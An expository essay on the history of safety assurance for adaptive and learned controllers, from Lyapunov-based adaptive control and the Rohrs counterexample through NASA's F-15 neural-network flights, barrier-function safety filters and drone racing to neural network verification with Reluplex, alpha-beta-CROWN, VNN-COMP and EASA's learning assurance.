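An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. An ordinary autopilot has fixed gains, the numbers that set how strongly it corrects an error. Gains that suit an aircraft at one speed may be wrong at twice that speed. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes an early solution from 1958, the "MIT rule". It moved each gain in the direction that reduced the error, much as gradient descent trains a neural network. The rule could make a system unstable if the adjustment lagged too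 far behind the error, so in the following years theorists rebuilt the method on Lyapunov functions.

### How the stability proofs worked

The squared temperature gap in the heating example was a simple Lyapunov function. In general, a Lyapunov function V gives every state x, measured from the target, a number that grows without limit as x does and satisfies

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and dV/dt < 0 whenever x ≠ 0.

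A system with such a function always settles at its target. For an adaptive controller, V also has to cover the gains, since they change too. Suppose a machine obeys dx/dt = ax + u, where u is the control and the designer does not know a. If a is positive, x runs away when left alone. The controller applies u = −kx and raises its gain k for as long as any error remains, by the rule dk/dt = x². Take

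V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/2.

The first term measures the error, and the second measures how far the gain is from a value that would certainly be high enough. Differentiating gives

dV/dt = x(ax − kx) + (k − a − 1)x² = −x².

So V never rises, the gain k stays bounded and the error x goes to zero, whatever a is. The proof's weak point is that dV/dt depends only on x. When x is zero, V is constant at any gain, so the proof gives no reason for k to approach a particular value.

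A small constant disturbance d, such as a steady wind, keeps the error from reaching zero. The error stays near d/(k − a) instead, so the gain k rises for ever, roughly as the cube root of 3d²t. In these equations the rising gain does no harm, because it only makes the error smaller. But real motors and sensors take time to respond, and a controller that reacts very strongly to slightly old measurements makes oscillations grow.

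### The Rohrs counterexample

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) demonstrated this failure in the leading algorithms of the time. The stability proofs all assumed the designer knew the machine's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between the control and the output. Nobody knows this for a physical machine, because every machine has fast vibrations and delays that the model omits.

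Their test system behaved almost like a simple first-order one, except for two extra modes that died away about 15 times faster. They gave it a steady command of 2.0 and added a sinusoidal disturbance of size 0.5 to the output. The output seemed to have settled for several hundred seconds, while the feedback gain drifted away from its starting size of 0.65. The gain eventually passed about 17, the point at which a standard calculation shows this system becomes unstable.

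The same thing happened with a constant disturbance and no command. Shrinking the disturbance only delayed the failure. The time to failure grew with the inverse square of the disturbance's size, so halving the disturbance made the system last four times as long, as it would in the small example above. A test of a few minutes would have shown nothing wrong with such a controller, and so would have been as misleading as the proof.

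Rohrs and colleagues also found a faster kind of failure. At 16.1 radians per second, their system's response lagged by exactly half a cycle, so each correction made the error worse. A command containing that frequency destabilised the system within 20 seconds, but a slightly larger one at half the frequency caused no trouble. They concluded that engineers should use the published algorithms only with "safety nets", such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable.

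The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, directly after the paper. Åström accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A constant command carries enough information to determine only one number, and the controller was adjusting two, so disturbances could push the pair along a curve of equally good settings. On this view, the remedy is a more varied command, or a controller that stops adapting when the data are uninformative. He stated the rule as "don't fit a model to bad data", and thanked Rohrs, then a young researcher, for challenging "the adaptive establishment".

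Theorists repaired the proofs over the following years. One repair adds a leak to the learning rule, for example dk/dt = x² − 0.01k, which keeps pulling the gain back towards zero. With the leak, the error stays small but no longer vanishes. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that machine learning researchers do something very similar, called regularisation, when they penalise large weights.

Another repair, projection, stops a gain at a limit the designer sets in advance. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps simple systems bounded for a stated class of fast dynamics, and demonstrates this on the Rohrs example. Other theorists followed Åström's approach and proved stability for commands that vary enough relative to the disturbance.

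These repairs replaced an assumption that is always false with assumptions that an engineer can often check, such as an upper limit on the right gain. That settled most of the technical dispute, but not the question of what happens when a neural network does the adapting. Annaswamy and Fradkov warn that a network trained thoroughly under one set of conditions is prone to sudden bursts of large error if the machine changes in an unanticipated way. In 2021 they still listed analyzing such systems as an open problem.

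### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA had to convince itself that such a system was safe to fly well before anyone had solved that problem. Its Dryden centre in California wanted a controller that could relearn within seconds how to fly a damaged aircraft. In 2006 it began letting neural networks learn in flight on a heavily modified F-15. The flight computers simulated damage, for instance by freezing one side of the horizontal tail.

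*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how the team argued that the flights were safe. The networks added corrections to the commands of a more conventional controller. A Lyapunov proof showed that the tracking error and the network weights would stay bounded, and the learning rule had a term to restrain the weights, much like the leak described above.

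The team did not rely on the proof for safety. The networks ran on a single processor with no backup, so a fault could in principle produce any command. The engineers therefore assumed the worst command they could think of, a "hardover", in which a control surface swings rapidly to one side and stays there. They then considered how the rest of the aircraft would respond.

Their first answer was a set of limits on speed, altitude, angles and accelerations. If the aircraft went outside any of them, the flight computers switched the networks off and returned to the conventional control laws. This failed badly in simulation, where a hardover in pitch tripped the limit at 6 g but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

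The team then built a "floating limiter", a moving window around the networks' command. The command could change at any speed within the window, but the window drifted slowly, so a sustained push in one direction soon reached the edge. The networks then had to stop learning, and if the push continued for a fraction of a second, they were switched off. With the limiter, the simulated peak fell to about 2.3 g.

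To check the limiter, the engineers simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover at a different half-second in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They normally flew a test condition only if the predicted load stayed within 80 percent of the airframe's design load. In some simulations, though, the limiter switched the networks off moments after they started, typically when the imitated damage was most severe and a pilot would most want their help.

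This safety engineer's argument bounds the harm from any command the network might produce, so it would have worked almost as well for a network with no stability proof. It does not show whether the network performs well. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report mixed results with the frozen tail surface in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft also tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot tried to correct it.

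### Barrier functions and safety filters

NASA's engineers tuned their limiter by simulation. A control barrier function does a similar job with a proof, and Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada helped to make the modern version popular in 2014 with an application to cruise control. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive at every safe state and negative at every unsafe one, and requires that

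dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h is large, so the system may approach the boundary quickly. Near it h is small, so the system must slow down. The condition implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts safe stays safe. For h to count as a control barrier function, some available control must satisfy the condition at every safe state.

A safety filter applies this rule to a learned controller that was designed separately. At each moment, if the controller's command does not satisfy the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that does.

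Suppose x is the position of a cart whose speed the controller sets directly, so that dx/dt = u, and x must not exceed 1. Take h = 1 − x and α = 1. Since dh/dt = −u, the condition becomes

u ≤ 1 − x.

When the cart is at x = 0.5, a learned controller outputs a speed of 2, and the filter reduces it to 0.5. Without the filter, the cart would pass the limit at x = 1 after a quarter of a second. With the filter, the remaining distance shrinks as 0.5e^(−t) even if the network keeps outputting 2, so the cart approaches the limit but never reaches it.

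The proof holds for any network, whether it has billions of weights or has learned nothing. This is a big advantage over verifying the network itself, which researchers have done for aircraft collision avoidance. But the proof depends on everything else in the loop, as small changes to the example show.

If an unnoticed tailwind adds 0.1 to the speed, the cart can settle at 1.1. A sensor that reads 0.05 too low lets it settle at 1.05. If the filter updates only every 1.5 seconds, the cart travels at 0.5 for that long and reaches 1.25 before the first correction. A designer who knows the size of these errors can allow for them. Requiring u ≤ 0.9 − x, for example, covers any tailwind up to 0.1, but the cart stops short when there is none.

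Leaving out part of the dynamics is more serious, as it was for Rohrs and colleagues. In a car, the pedals set acceleration and not speed. Then dh/dt is minus the speed, which the controller cannot change instantly, and the filter above may have no way to satisfy its own condition. The designer has to include the stopping distance, for instance with

h = 1 − x − v²/(2b),

where v is the speed towards the limit and b is the hardest braking available. This works only if b is right, so ice on the road would invalidate the guarantee. Formal driving rules for autonomous cars rest on similar reasoning about stopping distances.

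### Alchemy and street lights

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi took up the argument about understanding in the acceptance speech, saying that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had found useful ways to make glass and dye cloth, but had bad theories about why they worked. Rahimi thought this was acceptable for photo-sharing but less so for systems used in health care.

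Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He compared insisting on methods with good theory to searching for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there. Researchers, he recalled, had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would converge, although they worked well in practice.

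Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares machine learning with cryptography before Claude Shannon and public-key methods. The comparison is useful because cryptographers eventually gave much of their craft a mathematical basis.

The two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour they mainly meant controlled experiments that isolate one cause, as in physics, rather than beating benchmarks or trying things until they work. They also corrected one of their own examples. They had presented a training run ruined by a change in rounding as a sign of how fragile the methods were. A colleague who looked carefully found that the cause was an ordinary software bug, in which a parameter was rounded from 0.999 to 1 and led to divisions by zero.

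LeCun was right about the history of invention, and the later success of neural networks is strong evidence that waiting for proofs would have been a mistake. But a method can be worth researching long before it should be trusted to control an aircraft. The steam engine is an awkward example where safety is concerned, because boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century and more theory would have helped protect the people near them.

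### Random seeds and random search

Reinforcement learning was already a good test of the complaint about experiments. In it, a controller (usually called a policy) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, a conference paper from early 2018 by Peter Henderson and colleagues, examined how reliable the field's published results were.

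Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated two-legged animal run. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed so much that a reader would have taken them for the results of different algorithms. Many papers of the time reported five runs or fewer, so some of the improvements they reported may have been luck. Henderson and colleagues also found that different programmers' versions of the same algorithm could perform very differently.

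Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Recht then tried about the simplest method they could think of. Their controller was linear, meaning each output was a weighted sum of the measurements. They improved it by testing a small random change to the weights and its opposite, then moving the weights towards whichever did better. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), they reported that a lightly improved version of this method matched or beat much more complicated ones on the standard simulated walking tasks. It needed at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competitor. When they repeated the training with a hundred random seeds, their own results varied a lot too.

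These results mostly damaged the credibility of the benchmarks. If a linear controller can solve a task, success at that task is not evidence that a deep network is needed. But a linear controller that solves such a task may still fail when it has to work from camera images or on rough ground.

Recht's survey of the same year, *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, suggested testing learning methods on simple problems for which control theorists know the exact best controller, such as steering a system with linear dynamics at the lowest quadratic cost. If a method does badly on these problems, there is little reason to trust it on harder ones. In Recht's experiments, estimating the dynamics from a little data and then designing a controller for the estimated model took far fewer trials than adjusting the policy directly. The survey treats learning and control as one subject, and much of the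 later work in both fields has done the same.

### Walking robots and racing drones

The best evidence for learned controllers came from physical robots. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a controller in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. The real robot then ran faster than it had under earlier controllers and could get up after a fall. By 2022 ANYmal had used another learned controller to complete an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people, although nobody had a stability proof for walking on loose stones and wet grass.

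A hike does not show whether an older method could have done the same, because that requires testing both methods on the same machine and the same task. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, using small drones that had to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible.

They tested two forms of optimal control, which uses a mathematical model to calculate the best commands. Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then follows it moment by moment. Contouring control has a path to follow but chooses its own timing along it. The reinforcement learning controller had no planned route. Its reward at each step was, in essence,

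(previous distance to the next gate) − (current distance) − (a small penalty for rotating fast),

with a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing.

All three controllers used the same simple model of the drone, for either planning or training. Song and colleagues tested them in that model from 50 starting positions, then in a more realistic simulator, and finally on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs.

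| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | none finished | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | none finished | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

In the simple model, optimal control flew the fastest laps, as expected in theory. But the fastest possible flight uses all the available thrust, so a drone that drifts off course has none left to recover with. The real drone crashed straight after launch when it used trajectory tracking.

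Song and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning did better because it is a better optimiser. They trained a policy to follow the precomputed flight, the same goal that optimal control had. It followed the flight less accurately than optimal control did, and both did badly in the realistic simulator. They then kept the learning algorithm and changed only the goal, training a policy to make progress through the gates. This policy passed all the gates in the realistic simulator.

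"Reaching the limit in autonomous racing: Optimal control versus reinforcement learning" (2023) concluded that reinforcement learning outperformed optimal control in drone racing because it "optimizes a better objective". Optimal control needs a goal that a computer can solve for in milliseconds, so engineers replace "get through the gates quickly" with "stay close to this line". Once the real drone departs from the model, the line may be impossible to fly, but the controller keeps trying to return to it. The learned policy, which is rewarded for progress through the gates, has no line to return to, and it learned to leave more room at the edges of the gates.

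In the main comparison, only the learned policy could train on many random variations of the drone. The second experiment also rules this out as the explanation for the result, because its policies trained without those variations and their performance still depended on the goal.

The table slightly understates how well optimal control can perform. In earlier work, engineers had limited a real drone's thrust and got trajectory tracking to succeed every time, with laps of 6.12 seconds. Contouring control had produced reliable laps of about 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track. The learned policy was clearly faster on the real drone, but its 85 percent success rate was not the highest achieved on one. Speed matters more in racing, but an engineer designing a delivery drone might well prefer a slower, more reliable controller.

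Song and colleagues then built a more powerful drone, which reached 108 kilometres an hour and accelerated at more than 12 g. In June 2022 it beat three professional pilots, including a former world champion, after ten minutes of training on an ordinary workstation. Cameras around the arena gave the drone its almost exact position, an aid the pilots did not have. *Race to Recovery* (2026) notes that Swift, another drone trained by reinforcement learning, beat champion pilots with onboard sensing alone, and calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to control at the limits of a vehicle's grip.

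The more powerful drone also completed 15 test laps out of 15. By the formula for failure-free testing, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 18 percent of laps would fail, and the evidence is weaker than that because the laps came from just five flights. The drone results are very convincing evidence of performance, but much weaker evidence of how often the drone would crash.

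### Learned controllers with certificates

Recent work mostly tries to add a safety guarantee while keeping the performance of learning. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point to predictive safety filters as a method already in use. Such a filter uses a model to predict the system's behaviour several seconds ahead. It passes on the learned controller's command only if the system could still reach a safe state, for example by braking. Because the filter plans the whole stop, it accounts for the limits of a car's brakes without a designer having to find a suitable barrier function (a function that defines the safe states) by hand, although it still needs a good model.

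Ullrich and colleagues also mention the cruder approach of switching to a traditional controller when some threshold is crossed, as NASA did on the F-15. They find that it works on more kinds of system but limits what the AI can do. The floating limiter that cut out during the worst simulated damage is an example of this limitation.

Other researchers use learning to find the certificate. In 2019 Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained a neural network to serve as a Lyapunov function. A second program searched for states where the function failed to decrease, and the researchers added those states to the training data until the program could prove that none remained. The proof is essential because, as Annaswamy and Fradkov note, even a small violation of the condition can undo the stability argument. A network that satisfies the condition at a million sampled points could still violate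 it elsewhere.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025), Haoyu Li and colleagues train a controller and its Lyapunov function together, then check the pair with a verifier built for neural networks. Most work of this kind still uses textbook problems, such as pendulums and simplified drones, and the guarantees cover only the equations that model these systems. The guarantees therefore have the same limits as the proofs of the 1970s, though researchers now usually state those limits.

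Borrowing has also gone in the other direction. Angel Romero, Song and Davide Scaramuzza, who had all worked on the drone comparison, later built a policy with an optimal controller inside it and trained the whole policy by reinforcement learning. The learned part chooses the goal from moment to moment and the optimal controller works out the commands, so each does the job it did better than the other in the 2023 experiments.

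All these methods start from equations for how a physical state changes. Ullrich and colleagues want to extend control theory's concepts to AI systems in general. They acknowledge that its methods do not transfer directly, because a trained network has no such explicit equations and often does not act on a physical system. They propose new general definitions of stability and robustness, which other researchers would have to make precise for each class of system.

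## Verifying neural networks since 2010

A trained neural network is a short program. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its own fixed weights, adds up the results, usually replaces negative sums with zero, and passes the numbers to the next layer. Floyd's method of proof attaches true statements to points in a program, but nobody knows what statement to attach between the sixth and seventh layers of an image classifier, because the classifier's behaviour depends on millions of weights that no programmer wrote.

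The lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle. A camera image reaches the network as a list of brightness values, and engineers train a network to recognize pedestrians because nobody can define which lists show one. *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a blog post, quotes a 2003 survey's conclusion that neural networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification". Researchers who wanted to prove properties of networks therefore started with tasks where they could state at least one requirement as an inequality.

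### A robot arm in 2010

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella studied a network that used the angles of an industrial robot arm's six joints to predict how far its tip was from the centre of the workspace along one axis. They trained the network on 141 simulated positions, all within 0.35 metres of the centre. Its typical error on positions left out of training was 2.4 centimetres, which they considered very satisfactory. They then asked whether any permitted combination of angles could make the network predict a distance of more than 0.35 metres.

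The network's neurons used a smooth S-shaped curve, which is hard to reason about exactly. Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with a staircase of boxes. The curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so over a step of width p it rises by at most p/4, which sets the height of each box. If the boxed version never leaves the permitted range, the real network cannot either. If the boxed version does, the verifier reports the angles responsible and runs the real network on them. If the real network stays within the range, the boxes were too coarse, and the verifier tries again with narrower ones. Otherwise, the violation is real.

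The verifier found real violations of the 0.35 metre limit, and also of limits of 0.45 and 0.55 metres. It took about six seconds to prove that predictions never went beyond 0.575 metres. So a network with a typical error of 2.4 centimetres could predict a position 20 centimetres outside the region that contained all its training examples. Pulina and Tacchella also found they could make the network safer by retraining it on the false alarms, because these marked inputs where it had little margin.

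This was a real advance on testing, but the property was very weak. A network that always answered "zero" would have passed.

### A table replaced by 45 networks

The example that established the field came from aviation. Regulators require large commercial aircraft to carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. Its planned successor, ACAS X, has a version for drones called ACAS Xu, which tells the aircraft when to turn. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a decision problem with uncertain outcomes, computed the best advice for each situation, and stored it in a table.

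The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and the designers worried about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaced it with 45 neural networks needing less than 3 megabytes in total, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, and a left or right turn at either 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. The prototype chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

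Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers, which is tiny for image recognition, but earlier dedicated verifiers had handled only 10 to 20 neurons. The inputs also have a physical meaning, so people can write down some of what the system should do. For instance, the network should not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The old table also provides an independent record of the intended advice, which hardly any other network has.

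Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks that accept a continuous range of inputs.

### Why the cases multiply

The neurons in these networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Two of them make a network small enough to verify by hand:

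y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

Suppose the goal is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each neuron. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property, because the method does not account for the fact that the two neurons cannot both be large at once.

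Splitting on the sign of x proves that y stays within the limit of 1.5. If x is at least 0, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs -x, so y is again at most 1.

In each case, every neuron is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. The network is then a linear function, which existing tools handle easily. But each additional neuron can double the number of cases. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Some combinations are impossible, as "both on" nearly is in the example, but a verifier has to work out which ones.

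### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex, a verifier developed by Katz and colleagues, searches for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies both the constraints describing the network and the negation of the desired property. If no such input exists, the property holds. Reluplex delays splitting ReLUs into their active and inactive cases for as long as possible.

The search extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU. In the two-neuron network, suppose we ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with everything at zero and raises the output to 0.5. It then raises the first neuron's output to match, then that neuron's input, and finally x, reaching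 the solution x = 0.5 without splitting on any neuron. In the experiments, Reluplex split on a neuron only after repairing a mismatch between its two variables five times.

General-purpose solvers each solved at most three of eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with four hours allowed per query. Reluplex solved all eight, taking no more than 93 seconds on any of them.

The ten properties that mattered more took much longer to check. One of them requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and ran out of time on four others. It also proved that 42 networks never produce "clear of conflict" for an intruder straight ahead in the situations another property covers.

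Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is far off and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are built to favour repeating their previous advice. They may well have been right, but De Millo and colleagues had complained in 1979 about specifications changed to fit the program. In a different case, Reluplex searched for about 11 hours before finding an input where a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the designers planned to retrain the network.

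Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advice. A network is δ-locally robust at a point if its answer stays the same when each input changes by up to δ. At one of the five points they tried, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could, measured in rescaled units rather than feet or degrees. The longest of these proofs took four hours and covered one point on one small network.

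### A limit on every verifier

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so the long run times were not just due to poor engineering. NP-complete problems are among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. In this case, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

To show that finding one is hard, they turned a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks for true-or-false values that satisfy them all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. A clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

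1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up its n clauses, and the verifier asks whether the sum can reach n. It can if, and only if, the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly too, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

The argument works only if the inputs are limited to 0 and 1, and the device in the paper that was meant to ensure this does not work. It still allows every input to be 0.5. The three terms in each clause then add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied and every puzzle appears to have a solution. One fix is to require

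x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0

for each input between 0 and 1, since this holds only at the two ends. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange published a repaired proof in 2021, so the theorem stands. De Millo and colleagues would have enjoyed the episode, in which readers found a hole in a proof by verification researchers.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so a typical trained network may be easier to verify. Solvers for 3-SAT itself routinely handle large industrial problems, and Katz and colleagues saw something similar with Reluplex. After it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds it had computed often fixed all the others as on or off.

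### Better bounds, fewer splits

Later verifiers take this much further by working out tighter bounds before they split. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the two-neuron network, l is −1 and u is 1 for both neurons, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

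The x cancels, so the verifier proves the best possible limit without splitting. This was not possible with plain ranges because they did not keep x.

Straight lines are not always enough. Take g = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), again with x between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 0.5. The second neuron has a minus sign, so the verifier needs a line below it, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do. The best choice here is α = 0.5, which gives

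g ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.75.

To prove that g stays below 0.6, the verifier now has to split on the first neuron, and this one split is enough. When x is at most 0, both neurons are off and g is 0. When x is at least 0, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs at least x − 0.5, so g is at most 0.5.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for each case, discards the cases where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest. The number of cases can still double with each split, but early discards usually remove most of them. The leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, comes from a team led from the University of Illinois. Alpha refers to the slopes, which the tool adjusts by gradient ascent, and beta refers to extra adjustable numbers that carry the conditions from each split into the bounds. Both steps run on graphics processors, so verification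 uses much the same methods and hardware as training.

### A competition for verifiers

Verification researchers also adopted machine learning's way of comparing methods. Since 2020 they have held an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which tools try to prove or disprove the same properties of the same networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list its aims as comparing tools fairly, standardising file formats and bringing the community together. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

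The 2026 edition was much larger than the one before. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 13 tools, up from seven in the 2025 ranking, and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 questions. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions. Alpha-beta-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, and settled 3,164 of those questions, or 94 percent.

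The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92 percent, ahead of PyRAT in third place at 79 percent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had made Vibecheck in two months by directing Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to write it.

Progress since 2017 is easiest to see on ACAS Xu. The competition includes 186 questions based on the original ten properties, with a 116-second limit for each. Three tools settled all of them, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled most in less than three seconds each. In 2017, runs on some of the same questions took hours or days, or never finished.

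The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner's results on five of the benchmarks show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
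| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

In some of the VGG-16 questions, only a single pixel can change. Few neurons can then switch on or off, so a verifier has few cases to consider separately. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but every pixel can change by one brightness level out of 255, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. The benchmark can do little to expose a false proof, however, because its makers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples.

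The transformers in this benchmark have two or three layers and classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. They share a basic design with large language models, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Nothing in the competition suggests that these methods are close to proving useful properties of a whole model that large.

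The 94 percent counted as settled includes 1,182 counterexamples, so more than a third of the winner's answers showed that a network lacked the property. The share also depends on which questions people submit. Several benchmarks leave out cases that a simple method can prove, while others have become too easy. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed seven of the main track's 24 benchmarks, some with partners, and participants vote on which benchmarks to include in the track.

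Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple to see how much the standard techniques could do. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries bound propagation, without ever splitting the problem into smaller ones. It settled 46 percent of the questions. Like random search in reinforcement learning, it helps to show which benchmarks are too easy to reveal differences between more elaborate methods.

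The neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, has been good for the field. Before it, a research team could choose networks that suited its own verifier, but now other teams can submit questions that are hard for that verifier to settle. Kaulen, for example, submitted 60 questions about classifiers trained to be easier to certify, and the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN settled 38 of them.

### Learning assurance in European aviation

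Aviation regulators had a practical reason to follow this work, because the development assurance they accept for ordinary flight software depends on written requirements, and nobody can trace an individual neural network weight to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with an approach it calls learning assurance, which it began setting out in a 2020 report with the Swiss company Daedalean. It moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. An applicant defines the conditions in which the system will operate and shows that the training data cover them. The applicant must then show that the training process was controlled, that the model performs well on data kept back for testing, and that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one that passed those tests.

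Formal methods can supply some of the evidence about the trained model, especially about its stability under small changes. EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a joint report on this in April 2023, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Collins has also given VNN-COMP a benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe. The benchmark's networks estimate how much longer an aircraft part, such as a bearing, will last. Some of the properties to be verified require that small sensor errors not change the estimate much. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when a reading gets steadily worse, or to fall within an expected range for given readings.

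The benchmark's properties are requirements that a maintenance engineer would recognise, and current tools can check them. In 2026 seven tools settled all 62 questions and found 17 of the properties false. A regulator could use such a result as evidence for the properties that hold and as a list of inputs to investigate for those that fail.

EASA's guidance of March 2024 covered systems that assist people or work alongside them, and treated formal methods as one possible source of evidence. From November 2025 into February 2026, the agency held a public consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI. At the start of 2026, learning assurance was therefore still proposed guidance, and applicants could not yet treat it as a settled route to certification.

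### Proved advice and avoided collisions

The ten ACAS Xu properties concern single outputs from a network, so none of them rules out a collision. A collision depends on a sequence of outputs and on how the aircraft moves between them. Katz and colleagues knew this, and suggested combining their method with one that covered the aircraft's motion.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the full control loop. Their assumptions all favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that responds immediately to advisories, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They then rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. This let them run the networks on the inputs that came up instead of analysing the neurons.

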